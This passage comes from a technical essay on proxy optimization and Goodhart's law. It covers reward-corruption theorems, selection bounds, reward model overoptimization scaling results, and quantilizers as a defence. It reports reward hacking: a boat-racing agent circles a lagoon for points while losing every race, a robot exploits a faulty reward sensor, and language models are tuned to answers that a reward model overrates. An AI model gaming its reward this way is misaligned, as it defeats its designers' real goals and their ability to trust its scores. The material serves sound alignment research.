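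These results concern the hardest function in a broad class, and Berner and his co-authors leave open whether typical functions are as hard. Extra knowledge about the function can remove the difficulty. For example, if the true function is known to be a polynomial in one variable of degree below m, m samples determine it exactly.

### Corrupted rewards

An optimizer with no gaps in its data can see the score of every option and still fail because it can't tell which scores are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that moves between states and collects a reward between 0 and 1 in each. Every state has a true reward, which reflects what the designers want, and an observed reward, which the agent receives. These correspond to f and f̂. A state is *corrupt* if its two rewards differ. Regret is how much less true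 reward the agent collects over time than an agent that knew the environment from the start would.

One of the paper's examples is an agent that Amodei and Clark trained on a boat-racing game. The agent found that it could score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while it lost every race. Another example is an imagined house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and registers the maximum reward. The bound of 2ε assumes that the observed reward is always within ε of the true one. The paper considers this assumption but rejects it because all of its motivating examples violate it. In a corrupt state the observed reward may be high while the true reward is zero, so ε would have to be about as large as the whole reward range.

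Without any limit on corruption, no agent can do well in every environment. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which a state with true reward r instead has true reward 1 − r. The corruption differs between the two so that the observed rewards are the same. An agent acts only on what it observes, so it behaves identically in both.

Suppose it earns a total true reward of G over t steps in the original. It then earns t − G in the mirror image. If the best possible total in the original is M and the worst is m, the best possible total in the mirror image is t − m. The two regrets are therefore

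M − G in the original, and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image.

The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. M − m is also the most that any agent can lose in the original environment, so applying the argument to the environment where M − m is largest shows that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the worst possible. The house robot, for example, cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes.

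The paper acknowledges that this is unsurprising, because the observed rewards need not be related to the true ones. Its next theorem is more relevant to average error, because it assumes that nearly all the observed rewards are accurate. Of the n states that may be corrupt, at most two are. The agent can move between any of the n states in one step and stay in one as long as it likes. At least half of these states have a true reward of 1/2 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on.

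The theorem covers an ordinary agent, which maximizes observed reward, and one that allows for corruption. The second assigns a probability to every environment that fits the assumptions, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and maximizes expected true reward. Both agents can lose 1 − 1/n per step, close to the maximum of 1.

The proof again uses two environments that look the same to the agent. In the first, the agent visits every state and then settles on one state, s. The second has the same observed rewards, but the true reward of s is only 1/n, and the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. Only these two states are corrupt, so the environment fits the assumptions. Because the agent observes the same rewards, it settles on s again and gets 1 − 1/n less than the best possible reward at every step. With 10,000 states, the average error is at most about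 0.0002, but the agent loses 0.9999 per step.

This is also a worst case, and an agent might rightly give such an environment a very low probability. But the theorem rules out a guarantee based only on how few states are corrupt, so the paper's remedies change either the feedback the agent gets or how it chooses.

### When a small average error forces a small maximum

In these constructions, the error at one option gives no information about the error at its neighbours. This is often too pessimistic for physical designs. A simulator that overrates a robot with 30 cm legs by 10 points will probably overrate one with 30.1 cm legs by about as much. A large error then extends over many similar designs, which raises the average error.

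Suppose d numbers, each scaled from 0 to 1, describe each design, so the designs fill a unit cube in d dimensions. Suppose also that the reference distribution is uniform over the cube and that the error changes by at most L per unit of distance. Let h be the largest absolute error, which occurs at some design p.

- Within a distance of h/(2L) from p, the error can shrink by at most h/2, so it is still at least h/2.
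- The designs within that distance form a ball. Write c_d for the volume of a ball of radius 1, which is 2 in one dimension, 3.14 in two and 2.55 in ten. If the ball around p lies inside the cube, it contains a fraction c_d·(h/(2L))ᵈ of all designs.
- Those designs alone contribute at least (h/2)·c_d·(h/(2L))ᵈ to the average, so δ is at least that large.

Solving for h gives the limit on the peak:

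h ≤ 2(δLᵈ/c_d)^(1/(d+1))

With L = 1 and an average error of 0.0001, the largest error is at most 0.014 for one parameter but 0.80 for ten. If scores run from 0 to 1, the engineer with one parameter can lose at most 0.028, while with ten parameters the bound doesn't rule out her losing everything.

Inequalities of this kind are standard. *Uniqueness of blowups and Lojasiewicz inequalities* (2013) proves one with the same powers of δ and L and describes it as well known. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*, prove a version for the mean squared error. They count the whole cone under the peak, while the argument above counts only the part near the top.

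For the average absolute error, the same improvement replaces the factor 2 with (d+1)^(1/(d+1)), which lowers the limit in ten dimensions to 0.49. This limit cannot be reduced further, because a cone-shaped error with a height of 0.49 at the centre of the cube has an average of 0.0001. The peak can be higher at a corner, because most of the ball around it lies outside the cube and does not count towards the average. The table gives these limits for L = 1 and δ = 0.0001.

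| Number of parameters | Limit from the formula | Largest possible peak at the centre | Largest possible peak at a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.046 | 0.073 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.099 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.93 |

The corner figures matter because optimizers often push several parameters to the ends of their ranges.

The limits weaken with dimension because a ball in many dimensions has very little volume. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.4 spans 80% of the cube's width but fills less than 0.03% of it, so large errors throughout the ball hardly change the average. To halve the limit on the peak, the engineer has to cut the average error by a factor of 4 with one parameter and 2,048 with ten. A small average is therefore good evidence that no error is large when a design has one or two parameters and the error is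 smooth, but weak evidence when it has ten or more, however smooth the error is.

Testing designs on a grid bounds the error everywhere, because the error at any design is at most the error at the nearest tested design plus L times the distance between them. But a grid with ten values for each of ten parameters requires building ten billion designs. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026) proposes a method that fits a model and gives a guaranteed bound on its largest error. The guarantee depends on an optimizer finding the true maximum of the error, which becomes much harder as the dimension grows, so the paper warns that the method may only suit small problems.

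The engineer also needs to know L, which is itself a maximum over all designs. Finlay and colleagues estimated the corresponding constant for neural networks that classify images. The steepest change in output they measured at the test images, across all the networks, was 14. Multiplying together the limits for each layer gives an upper bound for every possible input, and these bounds were between 10¹² and 10²³. The formula needs a value that holds everywhere, and with an L of 10¹² it excludes nothing.

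Some errors have no finite L. A software bug may affect one combination of settings but not nearby ones, and contact between parts makes outcomes jump, since a foot either clears a step or hits it. Suppose a real robot needs legs of at least 30.2 cm to clear a step, but only 30.0 cm in the simulator. For lengths between the two, the simulator predicts success and the real robot fails. If leg lengths range from 20 to 40 cm, these lengths make up only 1% of the designs and barely affect the average error. If shorter legs also make the robot faster, the optimizer picks 30.0 cm.

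## How the exploited error grows with the amount of search

A small average error is enough for an engineer who builds one design at random, but it guarantees almost nothing to one who scores every design and builds the one with the highest score. Most searches fall between these extremes, and how much error they exploit depends on how many designs they compare and how common very large errors are.

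### The best of n draws

In *best-of-n*, the simplest search to analyse, the engineer draws n options from the reference distribution, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. With model B, each draw has a 0.1% chance of hitting one of the ten designs that score 100 but are worth 40. The chance that n draws include at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 9.5% for 100 draws, 63% for 1,000 and 99.3% for 5,000. Whenever the draws include a flawed design, the engineer keeps one, because no other design scores above 90.

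A larger pool also contains better designs, and at first this matters more. Suppose the true values of the other designs lie evenly between 0 and 90, so that the best of n accurately scored draws is worth 90n/(n+1) on average. The winner then has these averages:

| Designs drawn | Chance of a flawed design in the pool | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 45 | 45 |
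| 10 | 1.0% | 82 | 81 |
| 40 | 3.9% | 88 | 86 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90 | 84 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 96 | 58 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 99.9 | 40 |

The score rises in every row, but the true value peaks at about 40 draws. By 5,000 draws it is lower than the average for a design picked without any model. Model A's winner is always within 4 points of the best design in the pool, so 5,000 draws with model A would still give her about 86 or more.

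If the search is small, the average error gives a guarantee. A design can win only if it is among the draws, so its chance of winning is at most n times its chance of coming up in a single draw. The winner's expected absolute error is therefore at most nδ. The same reasoning applies to the best design in the pool, so the expected regret relative to that design is at most 2nδ. For model B and 50 draws, these limits are 3 and 6 points. At 100 draws, the limit on the winner's error is 6 points and the actual error is 5.7. At 1,000 draws, the limit is 60 points and the actual error is 38. For much larger searches, the limit exceeds the whole scale.

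### Error as noise

Model B concentrates all its error in ten designs. Many models are instead slightly wrong about everything, and we can naturally treat the error at each option as a random draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each option's score is then correct on average, but the winner's score is still too high on average because of the optimizer's curse.

The proof needs only the identity from *Valuing Winners*, disappointment − regret = f̂(c) − f(b). The chosen option scores at least as high as the best option, and the best option's score equals its true value on average. The right-hand side is therefore at least zero on average, so the expected disappointment is at least as large as the expected regret, which cannot be negative. The errors don't have to be independent or follow a bell curve. If the engineer's scores are unbiased, her average disappointment over many projects,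 which she can measure, is an upper limit on her average regret.

The optimizer's curse nearly disappears when the options' true values are far apart. In Smith and Winkler's three-option example, the expected disappointment is only 0.07 standard errors when the true values are three standard errors apart.

How fast does the disappointment grow with the number of options? Suppose the errors are light-tailed in the sense that, for every positive number λ, the average of exp(λe) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2), its value for a bell curve. Statisticians call such errors *sub-Gaussian*. The bound follows in three steps:

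- The largest of n errors is one of them, so exp(λ × largest error) is at most the sum of the n terms exp(λe). Its average is therefore at most n·exp(λ²σ²/2).
- The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the expected largest error is at most (ln n)/λ + λσ²/2.
- This holds for every λ, and it is smallest at λ = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n).

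The chosen option's error cannot exceed the largest error among the n options, so the expected disappointment is at most σ√(2 ln n). This bound is about 3.0σ for 100 options and 5.3σ for a million, so searching ten thousand times as many options raises it by only a little more than 2σ.

The bound depends heavily on the errors having light tails. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values, though rare, are far more common than under a bell curve. The table gives the expected disappointment, in multiples of σ, when all the options are equally good and their errors are independent. The power-law error exceeds a large value t with probability proportional to 1/t³.

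| Options compared | Bound σ√(2 ln n) | Bell-curve error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 13.4 | 155 |

Model B fits the heavy-tailed case. Its errors have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so the bell-curve bound for 10,000 designs would be about 8 points, but its actual disappointment is 60. Errors on a scale from 0 to 100 cannot strictly have a heavy tail, because they cannot exceed 100. The practical question is whether they follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to values large enough to do harm.

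A simulator's error doesn't vary from run to run as measurement noise does, so the probabilities have to describe the engineer's uncertainty about errors she has not checked. The assumption that each error has mean zero is strong for a simulator, because one that underestimates friction will overrate every fast design.

### Correcting the forecast

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each score with a *prior*, which is the distribution of true values that the engineer expects before she sees any scores. Suppose that true values follow a bell curve around 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and that the error has a standard deviation of 5. The variance of the true values is 100 and that of the errors is 25, so 80% of the variance in the scores comes from the true values. Bayes' rule then gives

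corrected estimate = 60 + 0.8 × (score − 60)

and a score of 90 becomes an estimate of 84.

If the prior is correct, this correction removes all the expected disappointment, however many designs she compares. Each corrected estimate is a design's expected true value given all the scores. Her choice depends only on the scores, so learning which design she chose adds no information, and the estimate for the winner is as reliable as any other.

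The correction leaves her choice unchanged if it shrinks every score by the same proportion, but it can change her choice when some scores are noisier than others. If a cruder simulator with an error of 10 gives another design a score of 92, the correction shrinks that score to 76, so the design that scored 90 ranks higher.

Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage*. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's paper, points out that an imperfect prior leaves some of the bias in place. If the true values in the example have a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, the right estimate for a score of 90 is 75, so the engineer's estimate of 84 removes only 6 of the 15 points of expected disappointment. Other corrections are available for data from randomized experiments. Berman and colleagues compared several and found that none was best in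 every setting. Cross-fitting, which uses separate parts of the data to choose and to estimate, worked best when the treatments were similar. Resampling methods often had a low mean squared error when the treatments differed moderately.

### Counting information instead of options

The number of options exaggerates the problem if most of them never had a chance of winning. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, replace ln n with a quantity that measures how much the noise influenced the choice. This is the *mutual information* I between the choice and the noisy estimates. It is zero if the estimates have no influence on the choice, and larger the more the choice would change if someone collected the data again. For sub-Gaussian errors,

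expected disappointment ≤ σ√(2I)

If the engineer chooses a design before seeing the scores, both I and the expected disappointment are zero. If n designs are equally good and their errors are independent, each is equally likely to win, so I equals ln n and the bound is again σ√(2 ln n). If one of 10,000 designs is so good that it would win in 99% of repetitions, while the others share the remaining 1%, I is at most 0.15 and the bound is 0.54σ, compared with 4.3σ for equally good designs.

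If the engineer ranks n equally good options and picks at random among the top m instead of taking the top-ranked one, the bound becomes σ√(2 ln(n/m)). A random pick from the top 10,000 of a million options therefore has the same bound as the top-ranked of 100, about 3.0σ.

It also covers searches with several steps, where it is hard to count the options compared. Russo and Zou describe an analyst, Bob, who studies which genes are correlated with weight loss. He plots the data, chooses two time points to compare, drops the genes with low activity and then picks the strongest correlation. Looking at overall averages uses little information about the noise in any one correlation, while picking the highest uses a lot. An engineer who repeatedly changes a design based on simulated results is in a similar position. The information is usually hard to calculate, though, because it depends on the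 probability distribution of the errors, which she doesn't know. Russo and Zou extend the analysis to errors with exponential tails, but the bound with the square root fails for heavier tails.

### Whether the true value still rises

A growing disappointment is tolerable if the true value also grows. Thomas and Kwa studied when the true value grows in two AI Alignment Forum posts, which they later developed into a paper with Garriga-Alonso. They treat the options as random draws, write each score as true value plus error, and model a search as keeping only the options that score above a threshold t. A higher t represents a harder search.

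Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, explain the result by how an option reaches a very high score. Suppose that the true value and the error are independent, both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and their sum, the score, is 8. A value of 4 with an error of 4 is about nine million times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 8, because bell curves fall off so steeply. Options with high scores therefore have both a high value and a large error. If both densities instead fall off only as exp(−√x), an even split is about a third as likely as having all 8 come from either the value or the error. Options with high scores then have either a very high value or a very large error, and which kind dominates depends on whether the value or the error has the heavier tail.

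The sequel, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proves a theorem for each situation. Both theorems require the error to be independent of the true value and the true value to have a finite mean.

- **The gain disappears.** The error must be subexponential, which roughly means that when two errors add up to a very large total, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The tail of the true value must also be lighter than the tail of the error, by a factor that grows faster than t. As t rises, the expected true value of the selected options then returns to the average of all options, even though their scores keep rising.
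- **The gain continues.** The error's tail must be so light that exceeding t + 1 becomes vanishingly rare compared with exceeding t, as it does for a bell curve or a bounded error. If the true value has no upper limit, its expected value among the selected options then grows without limit.

If the error is heavy-tailed but the true value has a sufficiently heavier tail, the first theorem applies with the two swapped, and the search selects almost entirely for value. If both are normally distributed, the expected true value rises in proportion to the score. When the error has twice the standard deviation of the true value, each extra point of score adds a fifth of a point of expected true value.

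Thomas and Kwa call the disappearance of the gain "catastrophic Goodhart". A reader objected that returning to the average isn't a catastrophe, because the search began there. Thomas and Kwa replied that they chose the word to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an old skill when it learns a new one. They added that it is a bad outcome for a company if its safety training leaves a model no better than before.

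*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works through particular distributions, also assuming at first that the error is independent of the true value. If true values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and errors are exponential, the true value of the selected option rises with more search and then levels off, at about 0.9 when the average error is 0.1. If errors follow a power law, it rises, then drops sharply to the average of all options. With log-normal errors, it rose, fell and rose again in numerical calculations, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat with caution. Thomas and Kwa's first theorem covers log-normal errors, so any second rise must eventually disappear too.

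They also ask how selective a chooser can be before the score stops being informative among the remaining options. Suppose the correlation between score and true value is 0.99 over all options. Their formula allows a selection as narrow as the top one in fifty billion if the errors follow a bell curve. They suggest selecting no fewer than the top 14% if the errors follow a power law and the true value is bounded. With a correlation of 0.9, that minimum rises to about the top half. These figures are rough because the constants depend on the exact distributions, but they show how little can be inferred from a high correlation about the far end of the ranking.

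In a small simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang compared 100,000 versions of a program that recommends content to a user and adjusts it to the user's replies. They scored each version with a model that underestimated how quickly the user gets addicted to the content. The scores and the true values had a correlation of 0.8. The highest-scoring version scored 61,099 but had a true value of 986, while the best version had a true value of 56,539.

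### When the error depends on the true value

An error that is independent of the true value can make a search useless, but never worse on average than a random draw. For any fixed error, selecting scores above t means selecting true values above some level, which can only raise their average. Model B's errors aren't independent of the true value, because every design it overrates is worth 40 points. After 5,000 draws, it therefore did worse than a random draw, with 40 points against 45.

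Thomas and Kwa describe independence as a strong assumption, and commenters on the post thought it implausible. One gave the example of smiling faces, which usually indicate happy people but would not in a world with more artificial faces than people. An error of that kind appears only in unusual situations, which are the ones a strong search reaches.

Even when the score is unbiased and the error is light-tailed at every true value, the expected true value of the selected option can stop rising with more search. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example. True values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 where the true value is between −1 and 1 and is zero elsewhere. Very high scores then come almost entirely from options in the middle range, because an option with no error would need an extremely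 rare true value to score that high. The paper gives the limit of the expected true value as 0, but the correct limit appears to be 1, because the middle-range options with true values near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score.

If the error had a standard deviation of 2 everywhere, the true value of the chosen option would rise without limit as the search grew. Removing the error from the best and worst options reduces the average error by about a third but makes a strong search far less useful. The original search worked only because the model overrated good options as often and as much as mediocre ones.

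When the error depends on the true value, selection can also do far worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but a heavier tail where the true value is lower. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value of the selected options falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and distinguish four outcomes of ever stricter selection.

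| Outcome | Correlation between score and true value among the selected options | True value of the selected options |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Any | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Any | Falls to its minimum |

The earlier paper used "weak" and "strong" differently. It called the law weak if further optimization is useless and strong if it is harmful. Further optimization is harmful in Model B, which reaches 86 but ends at 40, so the law is strong there in the earlier sense. It is weak in the later sense because 40 is not the lowest value on the list.

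For bell curves, dependence changes less than one might expect. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if the model tends to overrate good options. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that, for a high threshold t, the expected true value of the selected options is about

t × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

They assume that a is larger than b. This guarantees that a + c, the covariance between the true value and the score, is positive, so the outcome is always benign. Without this assumption, the true value can fall as the score rises. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score, although both tails are light. If the errors were the same size but independent of the true value, it would rise by a fifth of a point.

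The other case has an exponential true value and a power-law error that tends to be largest where the true value is smallest. Stricter selection drives the true value to zero, its minimum, so the outcome is strong. The decline is faster when the error has a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold divides the expected true value by about 4 if the density of the error falls as the cube of its size, and by about 16 if it falls as the fifth power. The rule that lighter tails are safer therefore holds only if the error is independent of the true value, or nearly so.

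### A measured curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true value changes as a search gets stronger. They worked at OpenAI with language models of the GPT-3 generation, so the model sizes are from an earlier period. Human judgments of every answer would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which answer it rated higher. Here, the gold model is the true objective and each smaller one is a model of it.

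The team then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that it produces answers with higher scores. To compare amounts of search, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n−1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

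With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and with a gold score of zero for the original language model, the following curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly it turns into a loss. Both curves rise and then fall, as the true value did for model B. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Because d grows so slowly with n, a best-of-n curve that peaked at n = 150 would not lose its whole gain until about n = 26 million.

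The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails for very small d, where it implies an infinite slope.

Larger reward models were more robust to optimization. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size, and only β fell as the models grew. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons were about equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data. Average error can thus be a useful guide when the models are similar and the search is moderate.

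The size of the language model mattered less than the team had expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The search method mattered more. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare amounts of search between methods. The two methods looked more alike when the team plotted the gold score against the smaller model's score.

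Independent bell-curve noise cannot explain these curves, because with such noise the gold score would rise whenever the smaller model's score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, even at lengths where adding more no longer helps.

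Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 answers from a chat model. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, and a program that searched for high-scoring text found nothing extreme. Scores for random text were harder to classify. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, so the team thinks the decline in the 2022 experiment happened because error and quality are not independent, and answers with a large error tend to be bad. They don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models.

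The gold model in the experiment is itself a reward model, so the curves show what happens when a small model imitates a large one, not how far either departs from what people want. The smaller models also share the gold model's architecture, so their errors may be related to its errors. Gao and colleagues add that their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn against extrapolating the curves to systems that could.

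## Limiting how far the search may move from the data

An engineer who cannot make the model more accurate can still make the search less selective. The important quantity is the *density ratio*, which is how many times more likely the search is to choose an option than the reference distribution is to produce it. If this ratio is never large, a small average error under the reference distribution guarantees a small average error on the options the search chooses.

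### The density-ratio bound

Let p(x) be the probability that the reference distribution produces option x, and let π(x) be the probability that the optimizer chooses it. The density ratio is w(x) = π(x)/p(x). Suppose it is at most K for every option. Then

expected |e| at the choice = Σ π(x)|e(x)| = Σ p(x)w(x)|e(x)| ≤ K Σ p(x)|e(x)| = Kδ

The expected disappointment is therefore at most K times the average error. The proof makes no assumption about the tails of the error, the number of parameters or how the search works. The two limits derived earlier are special cases: an optimizer that always takes one of N equally weighted designs has K = N, which gives Nδ, and best-of-n has a K of at most n, which gives nδ. If the optimizer can choose an option that the reference distribution never produces, K is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the disappointment.

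A similar argument limits the optimizer's regret relative to other choosers under the same limit K. Let π have the highest expected score among these choosers, and let ρ be any other. Then ρ can have a higher true value than π only because of errors, so its advantage in true value is at most Σ |ρ(x) − π(x)||e(x)|. Both ρ(x) and π(x) lie between 0 and K·p(x), so they differ by at most K·p(x), and this advantage is at most Kδ.

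### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* ranks options from the reference distribution p by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random, in proportion to p. Each option it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as under p, so K = 1/q and the bound on expected error is δ/q. No other chooser with the same K has a higher expected score, because the quantilizer gives the highest-scoring options as much probability as the limit allows.

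If the engineer uses model B to choose from the top 1% of her list, the pool holds 100 designs, including all ten flawed ones. The expected overrating is (10/100) × 60 = 6 points, which equals the bound of 100 × 0.06, so the bound cannot be lowered in general. The table shows the result for other fractions, with the true values of the other designs again spread evenly between 0 and 90.

| Fraction kept (q) | Limit on the expected error (δ/q) | Chance of picking a flawed design | Average score | Average true value |
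|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.06 | 0.1% | 45 | 45 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 1% | 86 | 85 |
| 3% | 2 | 3.3% | 89 | 87 |
| 1% | 6 | 10% | 91 | 85 |
| 0.2% | 30 | 50% | 95 | 65 |
| 0.1% | 60 | 100% | 100 | 40 |

The best fraction is about 3%, and it gives slightly more than the 86 points that best-of-n reached at its peak.

The drawback is that a quantilizer rarely picks the best option. From the top 1% of this list, it picks the best design at most one time in a hundred. The loss is small here, since an accurate model's top 100 designs are all worth more than 89. But if only one design in 10,000 could get past the obstacle and the rest were worthless, the quantilizer would miss it 99 times in 100, while an ordinary search with an accurate model would always find it. The reference distribution also has to contain good options. Nearly every random assembly of bricks is presumably useless as a robot,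 so the top 1% of random assemblies would be mostly useless too. A distribution based on designs by competent people would work better.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a paper for a 2016 workshop. Its abstract, quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a program whose task is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. The bound covers this case because it holds for any cost that is never negative, even one that isn't part of the score. If one in a million trading plans by human traders would cause a crash, a plan drawn at random from their top 1% has at most a one in 10,000 chance of causing one.

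This protection weakens if the program quantilizes each step separately. Suppose it picks each day's trades from the most profitable tenth of what human traders do, and those are the aggressive trades. If human traders choose independently each day, they trade aggressively ten days in a row with probability one in ten billion, but the program does so every time. The density ratio for a whole sequence is the product of the ratios at each step, so a limit of 10 per day allows a ratio of 10¹⁰ over ten days. A quantilizer that ranks complete ten-day plans avoids this, but it needs a reference distribution over complete plans.

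### Quantilizing when some rewards are corrupt

Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent with corrupted rewards. Their quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least t and stays there. They prove that it does well in the environments where an ordinary agent, and even one that allows for corruption, can lose nearly the maximum at every step.

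Suppose that at most k of the n states are corrupt. The theorem also needs the assumptions described earlier, including that at least a share 1 − t of the states have a reward of t or more, for every t. The proof then takes three steps:

- The pool of states that pass the threshold contains at least (1 − t)n states.
- At most k of them are corrupt and, in the worst case, worth nothing. The chance of picking one of these is at most k/((1 − t)n), and every other state in the pool is worth at least t.
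- The expected true reward per step is therefore at least t(1 − k/((1 − t)n)). This is highest at t = 1 − √(k/n), where it equals (1 − √(k/n))².

The best possible reward is 1, so the regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(k/n))²

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the threshold is 0.97 and the regret is at most 0.06. About half of this bound comes from the risk of picking a corrupt state, and the rest comes from accepting any reward above 0.97.

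According to the paper, the assumption that the agent can stay wherever it likes typically fails outside toy problems. A more general version drops this assumption and samples high-reward policies instead of states. The policies must draw their rewards from separate sets of states, because otherwise many of them might collect their reward from the same corrupt state. The bound can be weak, since an agent that has to travel between good states collects less reward on the way. The paper describes this version as unsuitable for practical use.

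Randomness alone does not provide the guarantee. Many learning programs use *softmax* choice, which gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value. Suppose one action leads to an honest state with a reward of 0.99, and 99 others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Softmax choice spreads its probability over actions, so it reaches the corrupt state at least 99% of the time, however random it is. The quantilizing agent chooses at random between the two states instead, so it loses only about half the reward.

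Softmax choice has a limited density ratio if it picks among options drawn from the reference distribution. For example, with 100 draws scored from 0 to 100 and weighted by exp(score/50), each draw has at least e⁻² = 0.135 times the weight of any other. No draw is therefore chosen with a probability above 1/(1 + 99 × 0.135), or 7%. The density ratio is at most about 7, compared with 100 for always choosing the highest-scoring draw.

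The paper's experiments used a grid of 25 tiles with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner (Q-learning) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
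| Softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The formula gives a threshold of 0.8 for one corrupt tile in 25. That threshold was the best of the three when there were four goal tiles, but it hardly beat softmax when there was only one. Most tiles were worth only 0.1, so the grid did not meet the theorem's assumption that good states are common. Results also varied greatly between runs, because an agent that settles on the corrupt tile earns almost nothing.

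Quantilization suits problems in which the exploit scores only slightly higher than the intended behaviour. In the boat-racing game, circling in the lagoon scored about 20% more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues expect that a quantilizer could give up about 20% of the observed reward and choose among many winning policies.

### A limit on the average ratio

A single option with a large density ratio makes K large, even if the optimizer hardly ever chooses it. A softer measure averages the square of the ratio. The *chi-squared divergence* is

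χ² = Σ p(x)(w(x) − 1)² = Σ p(x)w(x)² − 1

It is zero if the optimizer chooses exactly as the reference distribution does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

expected |e| at the choice = Σ p(x)w(x)|e(x)| ≤ √(1 + χ²) × (root-mean-square error)

Suppose the engineer usually picks a design at random but one time in a hundred takes the design model B ranks highest. That design's density ratio is about 101, so the density-ratio bound allows an expected error of 6.1 points. The chi-squared divergence is only about 1 and model B's root-mean-square error is 1.9 points, so the chi-squared bound allows 2.7. The actual expected error is 0.66. If the engineer instead picks at random from the top 1% of the list, the density-ratio bound is tighter. It gives 6 points, which is the actual error, while the chi-squared bound gives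 19.

By the same inequality, if a quantity has a standard deviation of σ under the reference distribution, its average under the optimizer's choices differs from its reference average by at most σ√χ².

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, apply this to policies. Their reference distribution is the *occupancy measure* of a base policy, such as typical human driving. This is the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits over time, with later visits counting for less. They assume only that the scored reward has a positive correlation r with the true reward over what the base policy visits, not that the error is small everywhere.

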